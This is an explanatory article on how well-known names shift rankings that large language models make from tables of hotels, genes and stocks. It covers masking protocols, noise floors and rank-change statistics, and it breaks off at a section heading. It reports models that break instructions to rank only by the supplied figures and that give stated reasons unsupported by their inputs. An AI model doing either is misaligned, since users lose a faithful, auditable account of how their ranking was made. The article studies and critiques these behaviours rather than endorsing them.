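# How Well-Known Names Shift Rankings Made by Large Language Models from Structured Data

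## What it means for a name to promote a candidate

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now use these models to rank items from tables of data, such as genes that might make good drug targets, shares, hotels, job applicants or research papers. The user provides a row of figures for each candidate and asks for the best ones first. Name-driven promotion occurs when a candidate ranks higher under its recognisable name than it does with the same figures under a neutral code or an unknown name.

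Here is an invented example with three hotels, two of them made up and one from a chain that most people have heard of.

| Hotel (and its code) | Guest rating, out of 10 | Price per night | Order under codes | Order under names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor House (Hotel_01) | 8.6 | $180 | 1 | 2 |
| Hilton (Hotel_02) | 8.5 | $200 | 2 | 1 |
| Tarn Street Inn (Hotel_03) | 7.4 | $160 | 3 | 3 |

The Hilton costs more than Larkmoor House and has a slightly lower rating, so nobody going by those two columns would put it first. With the names showing it comes first anyway, and no figure has changed. The size of the effect is a subtraction:

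*promotion = rank under the code − rank under the name*

where the features (the labelled values on each row) and the rest of the prompt stay the same. The Hilton gets 2 − 1 = +1 and Larkmoor House gets 1 − 2 = −1. Over a complete ranking these shifts always sum to zero, so some other row pays for every promotion. Larkmoor House lost its place without anything being wrong with its own name.

Studies differ in whether they record a promotion as positive or negative. In *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026), the cancer gene KRAS ranked fifth when it was labeled Gene_088 and first when it was labeled KRAS. This change is +4 by the formula above but −4 in Cuccarese's tables, which subtract the ranks in the opposite order.

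### How a name gets into the ranking

A spreadsheet formula for the hotel job would use the rating and price columns and ignore the name. An LLM receives the whole table, names included, as one string of text. It generates its answer a word or part of a word at a time, using both that string and its parametric knowledge, which is information stored in its weights during training that it can recall without finding it in the prompt. The finished ranking doesn't show what came from the table and what came from parametric knowledge.

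The format of the request matters a little. *ListK* (2026), a study of sorting database rows with LLMs, distinguishes pointwise prompting (the model scores each candidate alone), pairwise prompting (it compares two at a time) and listwise prompting (it orders a whole list at once). Pairwise results must then be combined, for instance by a Borda count, which in its simplest form counts how many comparisons each candidate won. Pointwise scores show a name's effect most directly, since the prompt contains no other candidates, but according to *ListK* they are often unreliable.

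Labels can lead a model to use a good deal of outside knowledge. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, gave five LLMs a few worked examples from 20 scientific datasets and asked them to predict a number for each new row. With five examples, including the variables' names raised the median R² (roughly, the share of the variation that the predictions capture) by 0.343 compared with the same numbers without names. The gain shrank to 0.046 when the names were attached to the wrong columns, and vanished when they came from an unrelated field. These names label columns, whereas a hotel's name labels a row, so the result shows that labels can have this effect but not how large it is for candidates' names. The outside knowledge also improved the predictions, so a name effect is not necessarily contamination.

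### Four things a name can carry

"The name did it" is a coarse explanation, because a name can bring along several things that predict different results.

In the most minimal sense, a name promotes a candidate through familiarity alone. The string "Hilton" appears constantly in training text, and a model might favour it for that reason. This effect is hard to isolate because models nearly always associate famous names with facts as well. Common first names allow a fairly close test, since they don't refer to anyone in particular. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had small LLMs choose which of two first names better filled a blank in a sentence, and the models tended to choose the more popular name.

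A name can also lead the model to facts about the entity that the table leaves out, such as the existence of drugs against KRAS. Whether such a fact helps the candidate should depend on the question, since a huge conference centre may appeal to one guest and bother another. Recognition here means the model's ability to connect a name with a specific real entity. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests this strictly, giving a model credit only for stating a specific, true fact about the entity that it could not have guessed from the context. A fluent biography of the wrong person scores zero. A name may still be familiar to a model that fails this test on it.

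Reputation can be good or bad, but a bank famous for a fraud is as recognisable as one famous for prudence. If familiarity alone affected the ranking, both banks would rise, whereas if reputation affects it, the bank known for fraud should fall.

First names also hint at age, gender and race, and the models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested generally favoured names that sounded female, older and white. This effect is separate from recognition because it depends on group associations, occurs with invented names, and would remain if the model had never heard of anyone famous. Separating the two requires suitable control names. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, put a celebrity's full name and several substitutes into identical texts. The substitutes were a name with the same first name, a name with the same surname, a name that differed from the original by a single edit,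 and a synthetic name matched on region and gender. If an effect appears for the celebrity but not for the substitute with the same first name, it is unlikely to come from what the first name suggests about gender or age.

### A name as a fixed bonus

The simplest model of the effect treats the name as one more term in a sum. Suppose the LLM ranks the hotels as if it were computing

*score = rating − price/100 + name term*

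with a name term of 0.5 for the Hilton and zero for the others. (The "as if" matters. Nobody need suppose that an LLM holds such a formula.) On the figures alone Larkmoor House gets 8.6 − 1.8 = 6.8, the Hilton 8.5 − 2.0 = 6.5, and Tarn Street Inn 7.4 − 1.6 = 5.8. The name lifts the Hilton to 7.0 and into first place. Had Larkmoor House earned a rating of 9.0, its score would be 7.2 and the Hilton would stay second, name and all. The name decides when the feature gap is smaller than the name term.

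The model also expresses the name's effect in the units of the features. In the example, the name is worth half a rating point, or $50 a night. Real estimates can be much smaller. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found that a lead of about 0.075 stars was enough for an unknown skincare brand to match a famous one.

LLM choices are somewhat random, so a more realistic version converts the score gap *g* into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−g). The name then raises the Hilton's chance of beating Larkmoor House from 43% to 55% when the Hilton is 0.3 points behind on features, but only from 4.7% to 7.6% when it is 3 points behind. So in a list of winners, a name that always adds the same half point will look very much like a name that has an effect only in near-ties. Telling them apart requires probabilities, or at least many repeated choices at several sizes of gap.

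Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, fitted a model of this kind to actual LLM choices. Each of 28 LLMs booked rooms from cards describing 179 real New York hotels, and Kireyev regressed the choices on the differences between the options, with a separate term for each of five chains. For GPT-5.4, the Wyndham term was +2.17 relative to a comparable independent hotel, which multiplies the odds of a booking by nearly nine. Controlling for neighbourhood reduced the term to +1.23, or about 3.4 times the odds, so part of the apparent name effect was due to location. The remaining effect may partly reflect amenities, which the cards showed but Kireyev's listed controls leave out. Estimating a name term from real candidates under their real names carries this risk of confounding, which swapping names over identical features avoids.

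The additive model could also fail because a name might change how the LLM interprets the other columns, so that an 8.5 looks better on a Hilton than on an inn. This is the halo effect known from research on people, in which a general impression influences judgements of separate qualities. The name's effect would then depend on the values in the other columns, so no single name term could capture it.

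### A rational ranker would do much the same

Now suppose that the ranker is perfectly rational. Guest ratings are noisy measurements of how good a hotel is, and anyone who knows something about Hiltons has an expectation before looking at the rating. Bayes' rule, in its simplest setting, combines the two as a weighted average:

*estimate = k × score from the figures + (1 − k) × prior expectation*

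The weight *k* grows as the figures become more precise relative to the prior expectation. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) includes the same kind of average among the models of behaviour it fits to LLMs' estimates.

Let *k* be 0.75, and suppose the ranker expects 6.0 from a hotel it has never heard of and 7.5 from a Hilton. Larkmoor House scores 0.75 × 6.8 + 0.25 × 6.0 = 6.60. The Hilton scores 6.75 under its name and about 6.38 under a code. The named Hilton wins whenever it trails on the figures by less than (0.25/0.75) × 1.5 = 0.5, the same rule that the fixed bonus gave. A sensible reasoner with noisy data would also break near-ties by name, so finding this pattern in an LLM does not prove it irrational. Economists make a similar argument about statistical discrimination, in which employers judge an applicant partly by the average of the applicant's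 group. In both cases, the inference can be rational without settling whether anyone should act on it.

The two models make different predictions when the figures become more reliable. With *k* at 0.95, the Bayesian threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.08, while a fixed bonus stays the same. To detect this difference, an experiment must vary the quality of the evidence (a rating from 12 reviews against a rating from 12,000), not just the gap between candidates.

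A rational ranking also uses the prior only for information that the figures don't already contain. If the Hilton's good reputation rests on the same guest reviews that produced its 8.5, adding the reputation counts those reviews twice.

Ma and colleagues tested how Bayesian LLMs are in practice, using tasks in which only the names of two inputs, not the worked examples, could reveal their roles. In one task, a beam's depth affects its bending far more than its width does, but depth and width were equal in every example. The LLMs' predictions followed the names and tended to reverse when the researchers swapped the two names. The researchers then replaced the examples, one by one, with others that contradicted the names. On a scale where +1 means following the names and −1 means following the contradicting examples, the median was −0.24 once all five examples contradicted the names. Without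 informative names, the same examples brought it to −0.86. Four of the five LLMs behaved consistently with a Bayesian observer, though the weight on prior knowledge ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a departure in the direction that talk of "bias" would not lead one to expect. They measured how much an LLM's initial leaning between two answers survives when a tool or a user proposes one of them. Their law, in log-odds, is

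*final margin = weight × prior margin + push from the evidence*

and a Bayesian's weight is 1. On arithmetic problems the measured weights lay between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, an initial leaning of 9 to 1 counts as only about 2.4 to 1. If table rows worked the same way, LLMs would be making too little use of what they know about names. That is a large "if", since a proposed answer to a sum is a very different thing from a row of hotel ratings.

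### Summary numbers for two rankings

Three hotels can be compared by eye. Longer lists need a statistic, and the usual ones answer different questions.

Top-*k* overlap counts the candidates that appear in both of two top-*k* lists. If a coded and a named top 20 share 13 candidates, the overlap is 13, or 65%. The Jaccard index divides the shared candidates by all the distinct candidates in either list, which here gives 13/(20 + 20 − 13) = 13/27 ≈ 0.48. Since 0.48 looks much worse than 65%, it helps to check which measure a paper reports. Both ignore order within the lists, so KRAS could move from fifth to first without changing either.

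Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree on the order of candidates. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The three hotels make three pairs, one of which is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and exact opposites give −1. For two top-20 lists, the simplest calculation can use only the candidates that appear on both, so it leaves out any that the name moved onto or off the list.

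The flip rate, which suits single choices, is the share of decisions that change when only a supposedly irrelevant detail changes. If an LLM chooses between 100 pairs of hotels, first identified by codes and then by names, and 12 choices differ, the flip rate is 12%. The rate doesn't show which hotels gained from the changes, and the 12 flips are evidence of promotion only if they mostly favour the famous hotel. A 10 to 2 split in its favour would be such evidence, since 12 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

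### The noise floor

LLMs often give different answers to the same prompt because most services sample each word with some randomness. The noise floor is the rate at which a model's answer flips when nothing in the prompt has changed. If that rate is 11 in 100, then 12 flips in 100 after a change to the prompt mean little.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often an LLM's simulated clinical decisions change when the input stays the same. They ran one unchanged condition ten times on each of 16 invented patients, and the decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate varied from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution over controlled drugs. By their formula for yes-or-no decisions, if the model answers yes with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A model that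 answers yes 90% of the time therefore gives different answers in 18% of pairs.

A real effect adds only its square to the expected flip rate. Suppose an LLM picks a certain hotel half the time under a code and 60% of the time under its name. The floors for the two conditions are 50% and 48%, averaging 49%, and the expected flip rate between them is 50%, so a ten-point promotion raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor. A flip rate above the floor therefore suggests an effect, but there may be one even when the rate is at the floor. A better test is whether the changes favour the recognised name.

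An LLM's answers still vary when its randomness is turned down. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model take its most likely next word, and found that between 0.7% and 2.7% of items ever flipped across reruns. Harmless rewording of the prompt produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how variation from rewording can be mistaken for the effect of a specific change. Changing a patient's gender in medical exam questions flipped 14.9% of an LLM's answers, but paraphrasing a sentence flipped 14.1%, so the first figure alone does not show that the model is sensitive to gender.

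For names, the matching control is to swap one code for another, or one unknown name for another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names for each demographic group for a similar reason, so that a quirk of one name is not mistaken for an effect of the group. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) finds that the order in which candidates are listed can also change the ranking, and in the first-name experiment by Bhetwal and colleagues, listing order had a larger effect than gender, age, popularity or race. The coded and named prompts should therefore list the rows in the same order, preferably repeated over several shuffles.

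For lists, the baseline is the overlap between repeated runs of the same prompt. If two coded runs share 18 of their top 20 candidates, but a coded run and a named run share only 13, the names probably changed the list. If two coded runs share only 14, an overlap of 13 is little evidence that the names had an effect.

### Two standards for a good ranking

Suppose that the Hilton's promotion is real and well above the noise. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the user asked for.

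One standard is whether the ranking follows the instructions. If a user writes "rank strictly by the figures provided", the model should not use a remembered fact, even a true one. The other standard is whether the ranking is right about the world, so that the top-ranked hotel turns out to be the best stay and the top-ranked gene the best drug target. Wang and Song give the example of an LLM that has to record the occupation stated in a text. If the text names a famous actor but doesn't mention a job, the label "actor" would be true of the person but would break the instructions. They cross the two standards in a grid, which applies to the reasons behind a ranking as well as to labels on a text.

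| Reason for the ranking | True of the world | Not true of the world |
|---|---|---|
| In the table | Larkmoor House has the higher rating, and guests do prefer it | The table gives a price that is out of date |
| Not in the table | The Hilton has a pool, which the model remembers correctly | The model remembers a pool that closed years ago |

Every reason in the bottom row breaks an instruction to use only the figures. If reasons are judged by whether they are true, the remembered pool is a good reason because it exists, and the price is a bad one because it is out of date.

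The standards also require different evidence. Comparing coded with named rankings shows whether names changed the result, which is enough to establish that the model broke a figures-only instruction. It doesn't show which ranking was better. Judging accuracy requires an outcome to check against, such as which drugs were approved or which shares rose. Cuccarese accordingly claims only that hiding names makes an LLM's analysis easier to audit, not that it makes the analysis more accurate. A user who simply asks "which of these should I book?" has not imposed the figures-only standard.

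## Hiding the names: gene and stock rankings with and without identifiers

Masking replaces each candidate's name with a neutral code, such as Gene_088 for KRAS. Cuccarese developed a protocol for comparing masked and named rankings and tested it on cancer genes and US stocks. The protocol grew out of a system that used LLMs to search for drug targets, which are genes whose proteins a drug might usefully act on.

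### How the protocol works

Cuccarese sets out six steps and supplies scripts that automate most of them:

1. Find the columns that identify candidates, such as gene symbols, stock tickers or authors' names.
2. Build one map from names to codes that covers every dataset. A script collects each distinct name, shuffles the names using a fixed random seed and numbers them. A gene that occurs in three tables has the same code in all three, so the model can still combine them.
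3. Look for other features that betray a candidate's identity. Market value and sector together identify most of the largest companies, and in colorectal cancer a mutation frequency of 42% points to KRAS. The analyst can rescale such a column, sort its values into broad bins or drop it.
4. Shuffle the rows and write the prompt, leaving column headings, units and descriptions intact.
5. Send the masked prompt to a model in a fresh session and the named prompt to the same model in another, then compare the answers by overlap, changes of rank and stated reasons.
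6. Translate the codes back into names.

Finding every name that needs masking can be harder than it seems. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, masked genes in biological datasets and also had to rename cell types such as "CD14+ monocytes", because CD14 is a gene. They left out one question that described its gene only by function, as "the rod opsin gene", because it could not be answered once codes replaced the gene names in the data. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) masks S&P 500 companies before LLMs score them, and also replaces the names of subsidiaries and products.

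Masking the names also leaves the model able to use much of its outside knowledge, because the prompt still states which cancer is involved and what each column means. In *From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs rank Chinese shares identified by codes instead of names, then hid the columns' meanings too by relabelling them F1 to F9. This changed GPT-6 Astra's rankings more than blanking out all three valuation columns did, while the other three models' rankings changed more when the valuation figures were removed. Comparing masked and named prompts therefore isolates the effect of the candidates' names, which is only part of what a model's training contributes.

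### A hundred genes in each of four cancers

In the cancer experiment, Claude received 100 candidate genes per disease, each with seven numerical features. Three were the share of tumours with a mutation in the gene, a yes-or-no flag for whether the gene was significantly mutated, and pLI, which measures how poorly people tolerate losing a working copy of the gene. Another three were "convergence" scores. To calculate these, Cuccarese used three neural networks that place genes or their proteins on a kind of map, with similar ones close together. The scores show whether a gene's neighbours on each map include more of the cancer's significantly mutated genes than chance would predict. The last feature was the total number of neighbours. Cuccarese excluded data drawn from the research literature because researchers write more papers about famous genes.

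A scoring formula selected the 100 genes. An LLM had evolved the formula over 13 generations without seeing any gene names, and the formula was judged by how high it ranked the targets of approved drugs. Claude then received the selected genes in shuffled order and was told to rank the best 20 targets using only the supplied features.

| Cancer | Significantly mutated genes | Strength of signal, as labelled in the study | Genes in both top 20s | Approved targets found, masked and named |
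|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 30 | Strong | 18 (90%) | 6 of 6 in both |
| Pancreatic adenocarcinoma | 32 | Concentrated | 16 (80%) | 1 of 1 in both |
| Chromosomally unstable colorectal cancer | 300 | Moderate | 18 (90%) | 1 of 1 in both |
| Glioblastoma (IDH-wildtype) | 110 | Weak | 15 (75%) | 3 of 3 in both |

The average overlap was 84%, so about three genes in each top 20 changed when the names appeared. Both lists contained every approved target, which Cuccarese takes to mean that masking does not harm the recovery of known biology. This test is weak because both conditions got the maximum score, so it cannot detect any remaining difference between them. Two of the cancers also had only one target to find, and the formula that picked the candidates already favoured approved targets.

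The changes in rank are more striking. A positive number in the table below means the gene ranked higher under its own name.

| Gene | Cancer | Rank when masked | Rank when named | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNF43 | Pancreatic | 20 | 6 | +14 |
| PTEN | Glioblastoma | 15 | 3 | +12 |
| KRAS | Colorectal | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| DPP8 | Glioblastoma | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| SCN1A | Colorectal | 2 | 11 | −9 |
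| KCNH7 | Colorectal | 6 | 17 | −11 |

PTEN and KRAS are among the most heavily studied genes in cancer research, and the three genes that fell are not well known in that field. DPP8 had the strongest convergence scores of any glioblastoma gene on the list. When the names were shown, it dropped below established glioblastoma genes such as RB1, PIK3R1 and PDGFRA, whose features Cuccarese judged weaker.

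### Reasons that came from outside the table

Claude's written reasons are the most direct evidence that it used more than the table. When KRAS was named, Claude cited "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", referring to sotorasib and adagrasib, but none of the seven features concerns drugs. For RNF43, it cited "Wnt-pathway convergence". The table had convergence scores, but no listed feature mentioned the Wnt pathway.

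Baichoo, Sarkar and Wang (2026), in *V2G*, give a similar example with repeated runs. Their system decides which of several neighbouring genes explains a genetic variant's effect on a trait. At one site linked to LDL cholesterol, the evidence score ranked the gene TDRD15 first (0.94) and APOB second (0.78). The prompt's other evidence was a set of yes-or-no flags, identical for all four candidates. GPT-5.2 moved APOB to the top in all five runs because the APOB protein forms the structure of LDL particles, a fact not in the prompt. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, left TDRD15 first every time. APOB is the accepted answer, but Baichoo and colleagues do not count GPT-5.2's reranking as inference from the evidence. They separately tested prompts that held only the gene names and prompts that attached the names to the wrong rows.

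These reasons prove that outside knowledge got into the explanation, but not that it changed the gene's rank, because, as Zhang and Li point out, a model's written reasoning need not reflect what produced its answer. Models' explanations also contain unsupported claims about candidates whose names are hidden. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a trading model only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The company's name was hidden but the date was visible. The model's stated reasons for buying a share included that its "fundamental support remains strong", although the model had no information about the company's fundamentals or identity.

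A phrase that generic could be filler. The remark about covalent RAS inhibitors is much better evidence that the model recognized KRAS, because it is specific, true, and could not have been guessed from the table.

### Did Claude recognise Gene_088?

The masked prompt in the KRAS comparison contained a clue that the analyst is supposed to remove. Claude's reason for ranking Gene_088 fifth begins with its "very high mutation frequency (42.1%)", and according to the protocol's third step, a figure of about 42% in colorectal cancer identifies KRAS. If a model identifies a masked candidate from its remaining features (re-identification), the masked ranking no longer shows what the model would do without the name.

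The rest of the evidence on this point is muddled. A side-by-side summary of the two justifications gives the mutation frequency as 38%, for what should be the same gene in the same cancer. It also attributes a mention of a "codon-12 hotspot" to both justifications and a remark about mutations in the GTPase domain to the masked one. Neither detail is among the seven features, but both fit KRAS, a GTPase most often mutated at codon 12.

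This could have happened in a few ways. The prompt may have contained more columns than the seven Cuccarese lists, and the extra ones would have identified KRAS even more plainly than its mutation frequency did. Claude may instead have recognised the gene and filled in the details from memory. Or the summary may mix up material from different runs, which the two mutation figures make rather plausible. In either of the first two cases, the masking hid KRAS's name but not its identity, so its promotion of four places probably understates the effect of hiding its identity properly. Claude could have recognised KRAS and still ranked it fifth, because a model can recognise a gene and still rank it by its figures.

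A simple check is to ask models to identify the masked candidates. Zhu and colleagues gave ten LLMs the same masked data on Chinese shares that the trading model saw, and asked each to name the company in 200 cases. The best got 3.0% right on the first guess and 10.2% within five guesses. Genes may be easier to identify. When Zhang and Li masked ten gene questions and withheld the data, the models still answered one of them correctly 80% of the time, because they recognised the study from its background description and remembered its main finding.

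### Fame, druggability and gene length

Claude had instructions to use only the supplied features, so it violated them by ranking KRAS higher for its druggability. This may not have made the ranking worse, because a gene that existing drugs can reach is, other things equal, a better drug target.

Ye (2026), in *Separating Genetic and Protein Evidence in Open Targets*, deals with the same tension without an LLM. Open Targets is a public database that combines genetic evidence, druggability, clinical history and other factors into one overall score for each gene-disease pair. For Alzheimer's disease, that score ranks ACHE tenth because existing drugs act on it to relieve symptoms, although Ye's measure of its genetic support is zero. Scoring genetic evidence separately from protein-related evidence (which includes druggability) and then combining the two moves ACHE to 36th. ACHE is a poor answer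 to the question of which genes have genetic support as causes of the disease, though Ye doesn't regard it as a false drug target. Anyone who wants druggability to count for KRAS could likewise add it as a column and see how much it counted.

The remembered fact about KRAS also has limited relevance to colorectal cancer, because sotorasib and adagrasib act only on the KRAS mutant G12C, which occurs in roughly 3 to 4% of these cancers.

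Claude's promotion of PTEN is harder to defend as a use of relevant knowledge. Claude moved it up because it is "the defining PI3K/AKT pathway tumor suppressor". A tumour suppressor restrains growth, and cancers benefit from losing it. Most drugs work by blocking a protein, which doesn't help when the protein is already missing. The loss of PTEN may point to other proteins worth blocking, but expert knowledge about druggability should, if anything, have moved PTEN itself down. RNF43, which Claude also moved up, is a tumour suppressor too. Both promotions look more like an effect of the genes' importance in the literature, which doesn't determine whether they are good drug targets.

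The demotions of SCN1A and KCNH7, however, could be biologically sound. Mutations occur partly at random, so a long gene collects more of them than a short one even if it contributes nothing to the cancer. SCN1A encodes a sodium channel that works mainly in the brain and is about ten times as long as the KRAS protein. KCNH7 encodes a potassium channel, also best known from nerve cells. A cancer biologist who saw either gene near the top of a colorectal cancer list would suspect that it ranked high because of its length.

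None of the seven features records gene length. The significance flag should correct for it, but the flag marked 300 genes in colorectal cancer, compared with 30 in leukaemias. Colorectal tumours do carry more mutations, but the 300 probably include some genes that are often mutated only because they are long. Any such errors would also affect the convergence scores. Ion channels resemble one another, so they lie close together on the neural networks' maps, and each wrongly flagged channel raises its neighbours' scores. SCN1A had the best convergence across all three maps, but that might reflect the same flagging errors each time.

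This is conjecture, but adding a column for gene length would be an easy test. The same explanation doesn't apply to DPP8, which encodes an enzyme of ordinary length.

### The missing noise floor

All the cancer results come from one masked run and one named run per disease. Cuccarese lists this as a limitation but reports no comparison of two masked runs, so the results don't show how many of the changes in rank would have happened even with the names hidden.

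The stock rankings by Wu and colleagues give some idea of what such a baseline might be. Each month they gave each model the same masked table five times, with 47 to 50 shares described by nine features, and compared the top fifths of the resulting rankings. Over 72 months, the average overlap between two runs was 83% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 91% for both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 95% for GPT-6 Astra. A top 20 from 100 genes is also a top fifth, so the percentages are at least on the same scale.

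The 90% overlaps for leukaemia and colorectal cancer are not unusual compared with those figures. The 80% for pancreatic cancer is slightly below the figure for the least stable of the four models, and only the 75% for glioblastoma is clearly lower. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, and Claude's noise floor on the gene tables could be higher or lower than any of these.

The individual rank changes are harder to attribute to noise alone, because a move of 12 or 14 places is large in a list of 20. But Cuccarese chose the six genes in the table as examples, and some gene will always have moved furthest between two noisy lists. Running the glioblastoma prompt ten times with gene names masked and ten times with them visible would show whether PTEN's two sets of ranks overlap.

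The lack of a baseline also weakens the claim that names matter more when the data are ambiguous. Cuccarese argues that the model follows the features when they clearly separate the candidates and draws on remembered knowledge when they don't. The evidence is an overlap of 90% for leukaemia, where the signal was strong, and 75% for glioblastoma, where it was weak, a difference of three genes.

The cancers in between don't fit the pattern very well. Colorectal cancer, with a "moderate" signal, had the same overlap as leukaemia, and pancreatic cancer, with a "concentrated" one, had less. The number of significantly mutated genes doesn't predict the overlap any better, because the cancer with the most such genes ties for the highest overlap. RNF43 moved further in pancreatic cancer than PTEN did in glioblastoma, although the study reports PTEN's move as the largest single shift, which would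 support the argument.

The idea is plausible, since names would reorder close candidates more often than distant ones under both the fixed name bonus and the rational ranker described earlier. But candidates with similar features also swap places more often through noise alone, when the prompt hasn't changed, so even a perfect relationship between ambiguity and overlap across 40 cancers wouldn't show that names were responsible. Showing that would require the overlap between a masked and a named run to fall further below the overlap between two masked runs as the data became more ambiguous.

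### Value stocks with and without tickers

In the second experiment, Cuccarese gave an LLM fundamentals for about 500 companies in the S&P 500 and asked for the 20 most attractive value investments, meaning shares that look cheap for what the company earns and owns. The features covered valuation, growth, profitability, debt and dividends. Cuccarese masked only the tickers, but also normalised the features within each sector to make it harder to recognise a giant company by its size.

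The stock comparison used five pairs of runs, each pair with a different random seed. The masked and named top 20s shared 12 to 14 companies in every pair and 13 on average, for a mean Jaccard index of 0.48. About a third of the recommendations therefore depended on whether the tickers were visible.

The narrow range shows only that the masked and named lists differ by a consistent amount. Two masked lists might also share about 13 companies every time. The five masked lists make ten pairs that could be used to check this, but the study does not report the comparison. The noise could well be higher here than in Wu and colleagues' experiments with 50 shares, because 500 companies leave many more near-ties around the cutoff. When they used about 500 shares, GPT-5.6 Luna gave identical scores to shares on both sides of the cutoff in 62 of 72 months. The seed presumably also changes the order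 of the rows. That made a modest difference for Luna, whose average rank correlation between runs was 0.91 with the same row order and 0.86 with different orders, and almost none for Sol.

Cuccarese attributes the difference to brand recognition and lists three stocks that moved consistently. Elevance Health (ELV) and Cigna (CI) ranked higher when named in four of the five pairs, and Coterra Energy (CTRA) ranked lower when named in three.

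These are odd examples of brand recognition. Elevance and Cigna are very large health insurers, and Cigna at least is familiar to many Americans, but neither is famous in the way that Apple or Coca-Cola is. Elevance has used its present name only since 2022. Coterra, a producer of oil and gas, is more obscure, so the direction of the three moves is compatible with a preference for famous companies. The study reports no measure of fame, though, and a count of news mentions for each company would have allowed a proper test. (The most famous companies may have had little chance to benefit. A share that is expensive on every measure won't reach a value investor's top 20 because of its name.)

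The consistency isn't strong evidence either. If a share were equally likely to move up or down in each pair, it would rise in at least four of five pairs about 19% of the time, and fall in at least three of five half the time. Among 20 shares, we would expect three or four to rise in at least four pairs by chance.

Besides being familiar, a ticker also identifies the company's industry, which normalising the features had obscured, and it may lead the model to draw on what investors have written about the company. For example, an analyst might reasonably be wary of a gas producer that looks cheap after a year of high gas prices. This experiment can't separate the effect of such knowledge from a bias toward familiar names.

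### Masked and named stocks on other models

Neither experiment has been replicated exactly on newer models, but related comparisons exist. Zhu and colleagues had the model Step-3.5-Flash trade shares from the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, with tickers and dates either visible or masked. When it saw real tickers, one of its stated reasons for buying Kweichow Moutai, a distiller, was that the company was a "liquor leader". When codes replaced the tickers, it cited only recent returns, volatility and losses. Given identifiers but no market data, it still traded when it saw real tickers but stayed in cash when it saw codes.

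Removing the identifiers hardly changed the trading results. When the model chose from a fixed table of candidates, the design closest to a ranking, its median return was −3.61% with identifiers and −3.76% without. The overlap between the shares bought would be a better measure of the names' effect, since two quite different portfolios can earn the same return. Still, the contrast is a reason not to judge the size of a name's effect from the reasons a model gives.

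*Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) measured bias in five LLMs' investment decisions, on a scale where zero means no bias, and tested the effect of removing each company's name and ticker. This masking brought Llama-4-Scout's score closer to zero than any other method in the study did, but it introduced bias in Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B, which had almost none before. The masked prompt also told the models that the identifier had been removed and instructed them to judge by the financial evidence alone, so it changed the instructions as well as the name. A clean comparison would include the same instruction to use only the evidence in both prompts.

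### When the data contradict the name

The strongest newer evidence comes from Zhang and Li, although their models answered multiple-choice questions instead of ranking a list. The questions were about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell. For example, the models had to choose the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. They worked as agents, writing and running their own code to analyse the files.

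For each question, the researchers also made a version of the data that supported a different answer, for example by swapping the measurements of two genes. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance, so they knew which answer the altered data supported. Ten of the questions named genes, and for these they ran everything again with codes in place of the names. The figures below combine results from three Claude models, with three runs per question.

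| Share of runs | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct with no data at all | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the data after the evidence was reversed | 58% | 93% |
| Kept the original answer after the evidence was reversed | 36% | 4% |

Accuracy on the original data barely changed, so the models could do the analysis without knowing which genes they were ranking. Hiding the names kept them from answering from memory, which removed most of their resistance to reversed evidence. Two OpenAI models behaved similarly. The share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 53% to 93% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 53% to 87% for GPT-5.6-Terra.

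This study did measure noise. Across all 18 questions, the Claude models gave the same answer in 98% of repeated runs on unchanged data, and in 98% of runs after harmless edits such as shuffling the cells. A change of 35 percentage points is far larger than that noise.

This result suggests that names can affect rankings even when the data are not close to a tie. The researchers had edited the data to favour a particular wrong answer, but with real names the models still gave the original answer in more than a third of runs. The earlier formula for a rational ranker allows for this, because the gap that a name can overcome grows with the difference in prior expectations. A textbook fact about a gene creates a much larger difference than a vague sense that one hotel chain is better than another. Most candidates in a ranking will fall between those extremes.

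In at least one case, a model had good reason to reject the data. The researchers had moved the measurements for RHO, a gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones, so the gene appeared most active in cones. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods". Its suspicion was correct, and a human biologist might well have said the same. But across the study's questions, most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so a user could not tell whether the model had considered the data and rejected it or had ignored it.

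## Identical products under known and unknown brand names

A masked gene keeps its real measurements, which can reveal its identity. Shopping tasks avoid this problem because researchers can invent the data. They give every product the same specifications, put a famous brand on one and made-up brands on the rest, and see which product the model recommends. Any consistent preference must then come from the names or from something else the researchers failed to keep equal.

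### One real brand among nine invented ones

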